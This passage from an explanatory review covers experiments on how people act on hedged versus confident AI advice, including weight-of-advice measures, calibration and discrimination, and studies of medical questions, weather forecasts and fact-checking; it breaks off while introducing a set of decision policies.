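# How People Act on Hedged and Decisive AI Advice

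## What hedged advice is and how its effect on decisions is measured

Hedged advice comes with a sign that it may be wrong, given in words, a number, a range or a visual mark, while decisive advice has no such sign. People have long received both kinds from doctors, weather forecasters and friends, and now also from AI systems. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run experiments to test whether a hedge changes what people do and whether the change leaves them better off.

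Someone might ask a chatbot whether you can catch Lyme disease from a person who has it. The chatbot could reply in any of these ways.

- Flat: "No, Lyme disease does not pass from person to person."
- Hedged in the first person: "I'm not sure, but it seems like Lyme disease does not pass from person to person."
- Hedged with a percentage: "I am 60% confident that Lyme disease does not pass from person to person."
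- Withheld: "I can't answer that question."

Researchers call the withheld answer an abstention. The hedged wordings resemble ones in actual use. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) took real answers from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant and replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a first-person hedge like the one above, or with an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". They left the rest of each answer unchanged, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the hedge. The percentage version follows a sample wording in Microsoft's design guidance for AI products.

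Someone who reads a hedged answer can treat the hedge as information, relying on the answer less or checking it, and so decide better. They can also drop the answer and use their own judgement, turn to another source that sounds more certain, or follow the answer as if it had no hedge. Whatever a person uses in place of the hedged advice, such as their own judgement, a search or another adviser, is their fallback, and the quality of their decision then depends largely on how good that fallback is.

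Chat logs show a little of this behaviour. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified the user's next message in 489,283 exchanges with AI assistants. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of those replies, and carried on in the rest. But a log doesn't show what the user went on to decide, or whether they opened another website. It also doesn't show trust, which is an attitude. Reliance is what a person does with the advice, and Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. To measure reliance, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without the advice, which requires an experiment.

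### The judge-advisor experiment

The usual design is the judge-advisor system, which was already standard when Bonaccio and Dalal reviewed the field in *Advice taking and decision-making* (2006). A participant, the judge, answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. The adviser can be a machine. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*) showed 89 people a patch of blue and orange pixels and asked for the proportion of each colour. The participants marked an estimate on a slider, saw a bot's estimate on a second slider, and answered again before the true proportion appeared.

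When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If the first estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and the final estimate is 46, the person has moved 6 of the 20 points between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because there is no distance to move. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, lost 2.33% of its answers for this reason. If the final estimate falls outside the interval between the first estimate and the advice, the weight is below 0 or above 1 and can't sensibly be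 read as a share.

People typically give human advisers a weight of about 0.3. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. They found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's own estimate egocentric discounting. The typical weight for human advisers may not apply to AI. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated the weight on a single AI source at 0.65, with a wide confidence interval (0.42 to 0.79). When participants saw two AI forecasts, the weights were 0.37 and 0.28 on the two AIs and 0.35 on the person's own first forecast.

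People can also have the same average weight but use advice differently. Someone who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it fully on the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 but never averages the advice with their own estimate. Love and colleagues recount that Soll and Larrick plotted the full distribution of weights and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. In Love and colleagues' own pixel task, however, plain averaging best described most participants. So if a hedge lowers the mean weight from 0.5 to 0.3, everyone may have moved a little less toward the advice, or some people may have ignored it entirely.

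When participants choose between options, there is no distance to measure, so experimenters count how often they switch to the AI's answer after first choosing a different one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recorded 206 such disagreements from 27 participants. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of switching. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory, but the direction is what one would expect, and it means that readers can differ considerably in how much they resist the same hedged advice, depending on how confident they already are.

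In a one-step variant, participants see the advice immediately and answer only once. Kim and colleagues used this design because they did not expect participants to be able to answer the study's medical questions unaided. It measures how often participants agree with the AI, including by coincidence. Participants who saw unhedged answers agreed with the AI on 80.9% of questions, but a group who never saw the AI gave the same answer as it did on 58.4%, so only the difference between groups can be used to measure reliance. The one-step design is closer to how people use a chatbot, since hardly anyone writes down a guess first. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer before showing the advice and four used the one-step design, with a few using both.

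Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. The older way of measuring overreliance includes cases where a person starts with a wrong answer, gets the same wrong answer from the AI, and keeps it, even though the advice may have changed nothing. A newer method, from Schemmer and colleagues, includes only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's was right and the other was wrong. The studies in the review were evenly split, with ten using each method, so two papers that both report "overreliance" may have counted different things.

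### Calibration and discrimination

Apart from how people respond to them, hedges can be good or bad in two separate respects, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. In an example from *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025), answers given with 75% confidence should be right 75% of the time. Discrimination is how well the hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

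A system can be well calibrated without good discrimination. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and attaches "70% confident" to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is only 0.5, because it states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong, and a user can't tell which 30 answers to distrust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about the usual score, expected calibration error, on which an AI that always states its overall accuracy gets a perfect zero. To compute the score, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

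Another AI might also get 70 of 100 answers right, but state 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% confidence in the other 50, of which 25 are right. Its calibration is also perfect. Its discrimination is about 0.74 (counting ties as half), so a user can use its stated confidence to judge which answers are more likely to be right.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) illustrates the reverse failure. An AI that attaches 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one separates them perfectly but is extremely overconfident about its errors. A user who took these numbers at face value would follow every wrong answer, while one who had worked out that 95% meant the answer was wrong would follow none.

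*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found two confidence signals with almost equal calibration error, but one separated right answers from wrong ones more than twice as well as the other by a related measure. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average.

### What an ideal reasoner does with a hedge

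Judging whether people respond badly to a hedge requires a standard for responding well, which decision theory provides. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a piece of information as how much it would reduce a person's expected loss if they made the best possible use of it. The value of a hedge, like that of any other information, is never negative, because a person can always ignore it. Even a random hedge does no harm to someone who knows it is random. When hedges make decisions worse, the cause is how people read them or what they do next.

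For numerical estimates, the ideal is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, provided that the errors are independent and neither side leans systematically high or low. Write $\sigma_p$ for the typical spread of the person's errors and $\sigma_a$ for the adviser's. The right weight on the advice is

$$w = \frac{1/\sigma_a^2}{1/\sigma_a^2 + 1/\sigma_p^2} = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

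With equal spreads, the weight is 0.5. If the adviser's spread is twice the person's, the weight is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. So someone who starts at 40 and hears 60 should end at 50 if the spreads are equal, and at 44 if the advice comes with a range twice as wide as their own uncertainty. The person who ended at 46 would have been right if the adviser's spread was about one and a half times their own. When Bailey and colleagues describe 50% as the rational use of advice, they assume an independent adviser about as good as oneself. Whether a lower weight is an error depends on the quality of the advice.

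For a choice between two options, odds are more convenient than probabilities. Suppose A and B are equally likely at the outset, and the person and the AI have independent evidence. The person is 60% sure of A, which is odds of 2 to 3 for B. The AI answers B with 90% confidence, which is odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying the two odds gives 2/3 × 9 = 6, or 6 to 1 for B, so the person should now be about 86% sure of B. If the AI had answered B with 60% confidence, the product would be 2/3 × 3/2 = 1, and the person should be undecided.

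A hedge in words works the same way once the person knows how often hedged answers are right. Suppose answers that begin with "I'm not sure, but" are right half the time. On a two-option question, such an answer gives no information, so a person who started at 60% for A should stay there. If unhedged answers are right 90% of the time, the person should treat an unhedged "B" as if the AI had said it was 90% confident in B. Someone who hears no hedges can use only the AI's overall accuracy. If that is 70%, an answer of B should move them from 60% for A to about 61% for B.

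These sums depend heavily on the assumption that the evidence is independent. If a doctor and an AI each reach 80% for the same diagnosis from separate evidence, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If both relied on the same blood test, the right answer is still 80%. Economists call the mistake of treating shared evidence as independent correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues show that when a person makes this mistake, a weak AI whose evidence partly overlaps with theirs can lead to worse decisions than having no AI at all. Calibration doesn't solve the problem. One natural rule is to side with whichever party is more confident, which also follows from the odds in the sums above. But *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which studies rules for combining calibrated predictions when nothing else is known about how they relate, concludes that real collaboration of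 this kind must at times have a significant downside.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured how far people fall short of the ideal response to advice, which they computed for each trial. In two experiments, 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, stated their confidence, and then saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence. There were seven advisers. Some were 20 points more or less accurate than the participant, and some were 20 points more or less confident. One had confidence that closely tracked its accuracy, and another had confidence unrelated to it. Participants adjusted to these differences, which generally helped them, but they gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence. They still did so in the experiment where they were told how good they and the adviser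 were, so ignorance of the adviser's quality can't be the whole explanation for poor use of confidence. However, judging moving dots is very different from answering medical questions, and the advisers used no words.

### A worked example

In this example, the AI is still right on 70 questions in 100, but it hedges in words instead of numbers. It answers half of the questions plainly and gets 90% of them right. It hedges on the other half and gets 50% right. The person who consults it would be right 65% of the time alone on each kind of question.

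If the person follows every answer, they are right 70% of the time, the average of 90% on the plain answers and 50% on the hedged ones. If they follow the plain answers and use their own judgement on the hedged ones, they are right 77.5% of the time, the average of 90% and 65%. The hedges add 7.5 points even though the AI's answers are no more accurate.

On yes-or-no questions, nobody with the same information could be right more than 77.5% of the time. Yet a person who reaches that limit still looks flawed if errors are counted in hindsight. Out of 100 questions, they will follow 5 plain answers that are wrong and make 17.5 errors on the 50 hedged questions. If their errors on the hedged questions are independent of the AI's, about half will fall where the AI was right, which counts as underreliance. The other half will fall where the AI gave the same wrong answer, which the older method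 counts as overreliance. With the 5 plain answers included, that makes nearly 14 cases of overreliance and about 9 of underreliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definitions on these grounds. They define the level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own, and call it too high or too low only by comparison with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information. They then split the lost accuracy into a part caused by relying too often or too rarely and a part caused by relying on the wrong occasions. A person who always follows the AI in the example loses 7.5 points, all of it from relying too often. A person who follows it on a random half of the questions gets 67.5% and loses ten points, nearly all of it from relying on the wrong occasions, since they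 rely about as often as they should. They call this second part discrimination loss, where discrimination means the person's ability to tell when to follow the AI. The two people need different help, and a count of overreliance alone would not distinguish them.

The 7.5-point gain depends on the numbers, and fairly small changes remove it.

| Case | AI right, plain answers | AI right, hedged answers | Fallback right on hedged questions | Always follow | Fall back when hedged |
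|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 90% | 50% | 65% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Person struggles on the same questions | 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Random hedges | 70% | 70% | 65% | 70% | 67.5% |
| Stronger AI | 95% | 80% | 65% | 87.5% | 80% |
| Rival source, 60% right | 90% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 75% |

If a person finds the same questions hard as the AI does and is right on only 50% of the hedged ones, the gain disappears, even though the hedges are just as informative. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which showing people the AI's confidence did not improve their decisions, because they also struggled with the cases where it was low.

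If the hedges fall at random, the hedged answers are also right 70% of the time. A person who replaces them with their own judgement, which is right 65% of the time, ends up at 67.5%, worse than if they had followed every answer. Kim and colleagues assigned their hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. But they also chose questions on which the AI was right exactly half the time, while participants without the AI, who mostly searched the web, got 74.2%, so anything that made people rely less on the AI would tend to raise their accuracy. A rise in accuracy in that experiment therefore does not prove that people used the hedges to find the wrong answers.

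The stronger AI is perhaps the most awkward case. It is right on 95% of its plain answers and 80% of its hedged ones, so its hedges are honest and informative: a hedged answer is four times as likely to be wrong. But people who fall back on their own judgement whenever it hedges still lower their overall accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, because their judgement is right only 65% of the time. If the AI withheld its hedged answers, everyone's accuracy would fall by the same amount, since everyone would have to rely on their own judgement for those questions.

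The rival source is always confident and is right 60% of the time. A person who consults it only when the AI hedges gets 75% of decisions right. That is better than following the AI throughout, but they would have done better still using their own judgement instead of the rival. A person who decides the rival is the better adviser and always follows it gets 60% right, ten points less than they would have got with an AI that never hedged.

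All the comparisons in the table come from one formula. If a share $h$ of the answers carry a hedge, the AI is right on a share $a$ of those, and the fallback is right on a share $f$ of the same questions, then falling back changes accuracy by

$$h \times (f - a)$$

The AI's accuracy on its plain answers cancels out, so by the formula a hedge helps whenever the person's fallback is more accurate than the hedged advice. Hedges also have to mark the AI's errors to be useful. If they don't, $a$ is just the AI's overall accuracy, and a person whose fallback beats that would do better still by not consulting the AI at all. Because $f$ varies from person to person, the same hedge can help one and hurt another. If an AI hedges half its answers and is right on 65% of those, a nurse who would be right on 80% of the same questions gains 7.5 percentage points by falling back, and a patient who would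 be right on 55% loses five.

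## The view that hedges help people decide better

An AI can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so readers often can't tell the two apart by how they sound. People who favour hedging argue that a hedge on doubtful answers shows readers where to slow down, check, or use what they already know. Readers can accept the other answers as before, so they should catch some errors with little extra work. Kim and colleagues note that researchers have called for language models to express uncertainty as a way to reduce overreliance.

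### The experiment with "I'm not sure, but"

Kim and colleagues ran their experiment in September 2023 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They excluded 252 of the 656 people who finished, for reasons such as failed attention checks and off-topic comments, which left 404. Everyone answered the same eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group of 104 saw unhedged AI answers, four right and four wrong. Another 92 saw the same answers with first-person hedges on a random half, and 94 saw them with impersonal hedges on a random half. The remaining 114 had no AI.

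People who saw only unhedged answers got 63.9% of the questions right. Those who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% and those who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9%, though only the first-person gain was statistically significant. People who worked without the AI got 74.2%.

Participants also reported checking more when an answer carried a hedge. In the first-person group, they reported searching the internet for 23.0% of questions with flat answers and 34.1% of those with hedged ones. They reported relying on the AI's answer for 73.2% and 57.4% of these questions, respectively. In the impersonal group, the average time per question rose from 1.84 minutes with flat answers to 2.23 with hedged ones. Thirteen people wrote that the hedges had prompted them to search, and eleven wrote that they had opened the links in the AI's answers. However, the tracked clicks did not confirm that hedges led people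 to open more links. The researchers estimated that the first-person group opened links on 14.3% of flat answers and 9.9% of hedged ones, a difference that was not significant.

Kim and colleagues then reported accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. These numbers come from separate statistical models, so they don't average exactly to the overall figures.

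| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flat answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, flat answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, flat answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. This looks like what the view predicts, because people caught more errors and lost few right answers. An impersonal hedge had larger effects, lowering accuracy by 11.7 points and raising it by 15.2 points in the same two cases. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a first-person hedge still did worse than people who had no AI.

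### What random hedges can show

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random so that their results would not depend on how a model's uncertainty is estimated. Random hedges can't show which answers are wrong, so the most likely reason for the higher accuracy is that people relied less on an AI that gave poor advice.

The numbers fit this explanation. People who had no AI were 10.6 points less accurate than people who saw only flat answers on the questions the AI got right, and 31.7 points more accurate on the ones it got wrong. So anything that pushed people away from this AI would have gained them about three points for every point they lost. First-person hedges raised accuracy by 8.4 points on the questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by 3.0 on the ones it got right, which is nearly the same ratio. Withholding the AI's answers on some of the questions might well have produced a similar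 pattern.

The same numbers give a rough idea of what would happen with a better AI. If the AI is right on a share $p$ of its answers and people react to a first-person hedge as they did here, a randomly placed hedge changes accuracy on the answers that carry it by

$$8.4(1 - p) - 3.0p$$

percentage points. At $p = 0.5$ this is a gain of 2.7 points. It reaches zero when the AI is right about 74% of the time, close to what people scored on their own, and at 90% it is a loss of 1.9 points. For impersonal hedges the gain disappears at about 57%, and the loss at 90% is 9 points. These are extrapolations from noisy estimates, and people might react differently to an AI they had found to be reliable. They do show how much the result owes to an AI that was wrong half the time.

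The first-person group got 75.7% right on hedged answers and 73.6% on flat ones, while people who never saw a hedge got only 63.9% right. Most of the group's advantage therefore appeared even on answers without a hedge. A supporter of hedging could say that a few hedges reminded people that the AI was fallible, so they read all of its answers more carefully. But the impersonal group showed no such benefit on the AI's flat wrong answers (32.8%, against 33.0% for people who saw only flat answers). With about a hundred people in each group, part of the first-person group's advantage may also be chance, and Kim and colleagues did not test this comparison.

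The experiment shows that people notice hedges and act on them. About nine in ten participants in the hedging groups said they had noticed the AI's uncertainty. Changing a few words at the start of an answer made people report relying on it less, and the first-person wording also made them less willing to use the system in future. Because the hedges were placed at random, the experiment can't show whether people decide better when hedges mark the answers most likely to be wrong. They might, since if the AI hedged only its wrong answers and people reacted as they did here, they would get the 8.4-point gain without the 3.0-point loss.

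### A hedge that marks the mistake

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested hedges on information that was actually wrong. Participants played the owner of a delivery business choosing between two SUVs, where the better choice was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a search tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model.

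In the first experiment, with 90 people and no hedges, the last pair of cars included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The AI tended to give this car's cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task called for the seats folded down. The right car was chosen by 93% of people using the search engine and 47% of those using the AI. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was strangely small for such a large car.

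In the second experiment, 120 participants used an AI search tool. One group saw no highlights. Another saw red highlights on any measurement to which the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less when it produced the number, and a third also saw green highlights on the remaining measurements. On the task where the AI tended to err, accuracy was 26% without highlights, 53% with red only and 58% with both colours. On the two routine tasks, where the AI was nearly always right, accuracy was high in all three groups.

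The researchers also examined how people caught the error, looking at participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison at once. Without highlights, 2 of 19 asked a useful follow-up question on the faulty task, the same number as on the routine task before it. With highlights, 5 of 24 asked one on the routine task and 15 of 31 on the faulty task. People with highlights therefore checked a little more when the answer was right and much more when it was wrong, which is what advocates of hedging hope for.

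Checking was unusually easy here, though. Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first query of the faulty task, so anyone who asked again would normally get the right answer. In the terms of the worked example, the hedged advice was nearly always wrong, and the fallback was nearly always right and took only one more query. Conditions will rarely be this good for real hedges. Even in these conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong car.

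### Whether people check, and whether it helps

A hedge might also help by making people think harder about what they already know. In *Understanding Uncertainty*, Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to think aloud while they estimated house prices with the help of an AI. The AI's uncertainty appeared as a quantile dot plot, which shows the range of likely prices as dots that each represent an equal share of the probability. If 3 dots out of 20 lie above $400,000, the chance that the house is worth more than that is 15%. Participants had to slow down to make sense of the plot, and they reasoned more analytically about the price. The study was qualitative, so it is better evidence about how people reason with a hedge than about how much their estimates improve.

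A smaller study of chatbot answers also supports this view. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people trivia answers, each with a link to a source that either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. Participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that did not. When they opened it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. Six people are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and participants could not search elsewhere.

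In the chat logs that Biswas and Lin studied, the effect is much smaller. After allowing for topic, model and answer length, the ratio of requests for evidence to plain acceptance was 10% higher for hedged answers, and the ratio of disputes to plain acceptance was 4% higher. The hedges may not have caused even these differences, since the AI may have hedged more on questions where people would have queried the answer anyway.

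*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), the closest follow-up to the medical experiment, is less encouraging. It also used eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, four of which the AI answered correctly. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, which is newer than the model behind the 2023 answers but still small by current standards. The study displayed the model's own uncertainty instead of hedging in words. One group of 48 people saw a single percentage for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that broke the answer into separate claims, each with its own percentage, and a third saw red shading on the words the model was least sure of. A further 48 people saw no display of uncertainty.

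None of the displays raised accuracy. It was 65.7% without any display, 61.7% with the single percentage, 64.6% with the diagram and 64.8% with the shaded words, and the differences were not significant. The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often.

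The single percentage did seem to lead people to check the AI's wrong answers more often. Participants who saw it reported using a web search on 51.2% of the questions the AI got wrong and 39.7% of those it got right, while people who saw no uncertainty showed no significant difference. The participants who saw the percentage still didn't get more answers right. One reason may be that the model was overconfident, so the display gave too little warning. Another may be that many participants looked things up and failed to find the answer. One participant, who got half of the questions right, reported carefully verifying everything through web searches and being very confident in the results.

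People in this study also had less to gain from a warning, because they were suspicious from the start. Many said an AI had given them wrong answers before, and the page offered a search panel and links beside every answer. Villavicencio and colleagues think such scepticism may make uncertainty displays less useful than designers expect. Participants needed at least an undergraduate degree, so this may not apply to everyone. The study also used percentages and colours, which may work differently from words, so it does not directly repeat the study that used "I'm not sure, but".

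Hedges may be useful even when accuracy stays the same, if they make people less sure of answers that could be wrong. Participants who saw no uncertainty rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.25 out of 5, although about a third of those answers were wrong. The rating fell to 4.09 with the single percentage and 3.96 with the diagram. *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge* (Subramanian, 2023) similarly suggests that uncertainty information could reduce overconfidence from using AI recommendations. A patient who is less sure may ask a doctor before acting, but these experiments end when the participant submits an answer, so they can't show whether people would seek that advice.

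### Evidence from weather forecasts

Well before chatbots were in common use, psychologists found that stating the uncertainty in a weather forecast could help people make better decisions. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, asked participants to act as the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they decided whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if ice formed. Some saw only the forecast low temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing. Those who saw the probability made decisions closer to the ones that would cost least over time, and they kept more trust in the forecast after it had been wrong.

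Suppose, for example, that salting a road costs $1,000 a night and ice on an unsalted road costs $6,000. Salting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above one in six, or about 17%. On each of 30 nights the forecast low is just above freezing, but the chance of ice is 5% on 20 of the nights and 30% on the other ten. A manager who sees only the temperature cannot tell these nights apart. Salting every night costs $30,000, and never salting costs $24,000 on average. A manager who sees the probabilities can salt on the ten risky nights for $10,000 and lose an average of $6,000 in total across the other 20, which brings the expected cost to $16,000.

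This manager saves $8,000 without looking anything up or knowing anything about the weather. The medical experiments can't show this kind of benefit because they, like the formula at the end of the worked example, count every wrong answer as equally bad. In many real decisions, one mistake is far worse than the other. Someone who learns that a mushroom has a 10% chance of being unsafe to eat should throw it away, even though the AI's best guess is that it's safe and that guess is more likely to be right than their own.

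LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, add that people differ in how much risk they can accept, so the same probability can rightly lead two people to different choices. They also suggest that people might trust forecasts with uncertainty estimates more, because a range seems right whenever the weather falls inside it, while a single number is nearly always slightly off. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of ice has made no obvious mistake if the road stays dry.

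Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, also used experimental economics to show that people can make good use of the margin of error in a temperature forecast. The review *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes growing evidence that people without training decide better when given numerical estimates of uncertainty, though they sometimes misread pictures of it. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, cautioned that it was still unclear whether everyone can use probabilities in forecasts equally well.

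*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2024) resembles the forecasting studies more than the chatbot experiments do. The researchers showed people an AI's predictions on three datasets, one of them about credit applicants, and calibrated the AI's stated uncertainty. People made better decisions when they saw the uncertainty as well as the predictions than when they saw the predictions alone.

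In both the weather studies and this one, people had a number they could compare with what was at stake. The road managers also knew the cost of each mistake and made the same kind of decision repeatedly. A chatbot user usually has none of these advantages. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but it seems safe to take these two medicines together" can't tell whether the chance of harm is 1% or 40%, and the right decision may well depend on which it is.

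## The view that hedges send people back to their own weaker judgement

Someone who reads a hedged answer still has to decide, and the nearest alternative is usually their own opinion. Critics of hedging argue that people overrate that opinion, so a hedge gives them an excuse to ignore advice that is uncertain but still better than their own judgement.

As AI improves, people who fall back on their own judgement lose more accuracy on hedged answers. In the worked example, they lost 15 points on the stronger AI's hedged answers. If the AI were right on 90% of those answers instead of 80%, they would lose 25. The total loss may still shrink, because a better AI should need to hedge less often. If this improved AI hedged only a tenth of its answers, falling back would lower overall accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with 7.5 in the example.

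### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how often people reach the right answer after seeing an AI's probability. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search on its subject. They then gave their own probability on a slider, and anything above 50% counted as answering "true". They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities. The August 2026 version of the paper adds estimates for a newer model.

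The probabilities came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024 and had no internet access during it. The researchers sorted its raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. They told participants that the resulting probabilities were calibrated and checked that they understood this.

The analysis rests on one function,

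$$V(x) = \Pr(\text{the person answers correctly} \mid \text{the AI's stated probability is } x)$$

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, always seeing the AI's probability. The researchers then estimated $V$ using local linear regression. For $V(0.6)$, for example, they took the judgements made when the AI's probability was near 60% and fitted a line to how often those judgements were right. They repeated this along the whole scale.

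They compared $V(x)$ with $\max(x, 1-x)$, the accuracy of following the AI. If the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, someone who answers "true" will be right 80% of the time. If it gives a 20% chance, someone who answers "false" will also be right 80% of the time. An ideal reasoner never does worse than this, because they can always follow the AI. Wherever $V(x)$ is lower, people lose accuracy by departing from the AI's advice.

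| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Participants did better than the AI when it gave a probability between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The gains and losses almost cancelled out. Participants were right on 73.5% of statements, compared with 73.3% if they had always copied the AI.

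This supports only part of the critics' case. When the AI was very unsure, people were right to fall back on their own judgement and searches. Doing so made them less accurate on answers that a chatbot might introduce with "probably", and also on answers the AI was nearly certain about. Hedging can't be the only reason people reject good advice, since they also reject advice with almost no hedge.

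Participants also worked harder when the AI was unsure. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. This fits the view that hedges prompt people to check, although Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the extra effort made only a small difference to the quality of what people found.

### Why people reject confident advice

People might give an AI's advice too little weight because they distrust it or because they overrate what they know. Participants' own probabilities were too extreme. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true.

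To separate the two explanations, the researchers also had people judge statements without seeing the AI's probability. These judgements showed how strong people's own evidence was. If statements that people rated 90% likely were true 75% of the time, the evidence behind that rating supported a probability of 75%. The researchers then worked out how people must have combined this evidence with the AI's probability to give the answers they did when they saw it. The method assumes that everyone combines the two in the same way, and the researchers did not preregister this analysis.

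In a simple version of the model, for a statement that is equally likely to be true or false at the outset, participants behaved as if

$$\text{final odds} = (\text{AI's odds})^{0.8} \times (\text{own odds})^{1.6}$$

If the AI's evidence and the person's are independent, an ideal reasoner would use an exponent of 1 for both. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 25% chance of being true, and the person's own evidence justifies 70%. The right odds are 1/3 × 7/3, or 7 to 9, which is a probability of about 44%, so the person should answer "false". With the participants' exponents, the odds are about 1.6 to 1, so the person is 62% sure the statement is true and gives the wrong answer.

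Participants' overconfidence in their own judgement reduced their accuracy far more than their misuse of the AI's advice did. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that accuracy would rise by 1.7 percentage points if people weighted their own evidence correctly, but by only 0.1 points if they weighted the AI's advice correctly. Perfect use of both would add only 2.2 points, so most of the participants' mistakes came from a lack of information. The researchers contrast these amateurs with professional radiologists, who in an earlier experiment undervalued the AI but did not overrate themselves.

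If overconfidence is the main problem, a more precise or better-worded hedge may do little to fix it. These participants already had a calibrated number and gave it roughly the right weight, but they gave too much weight to their own evidence.

### Five ways to use the AI's probability

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. Under three of the policies, people made every decision. Under the other two, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and left the rest to people. The accuracy figures for those two policies include the AI's decisions.

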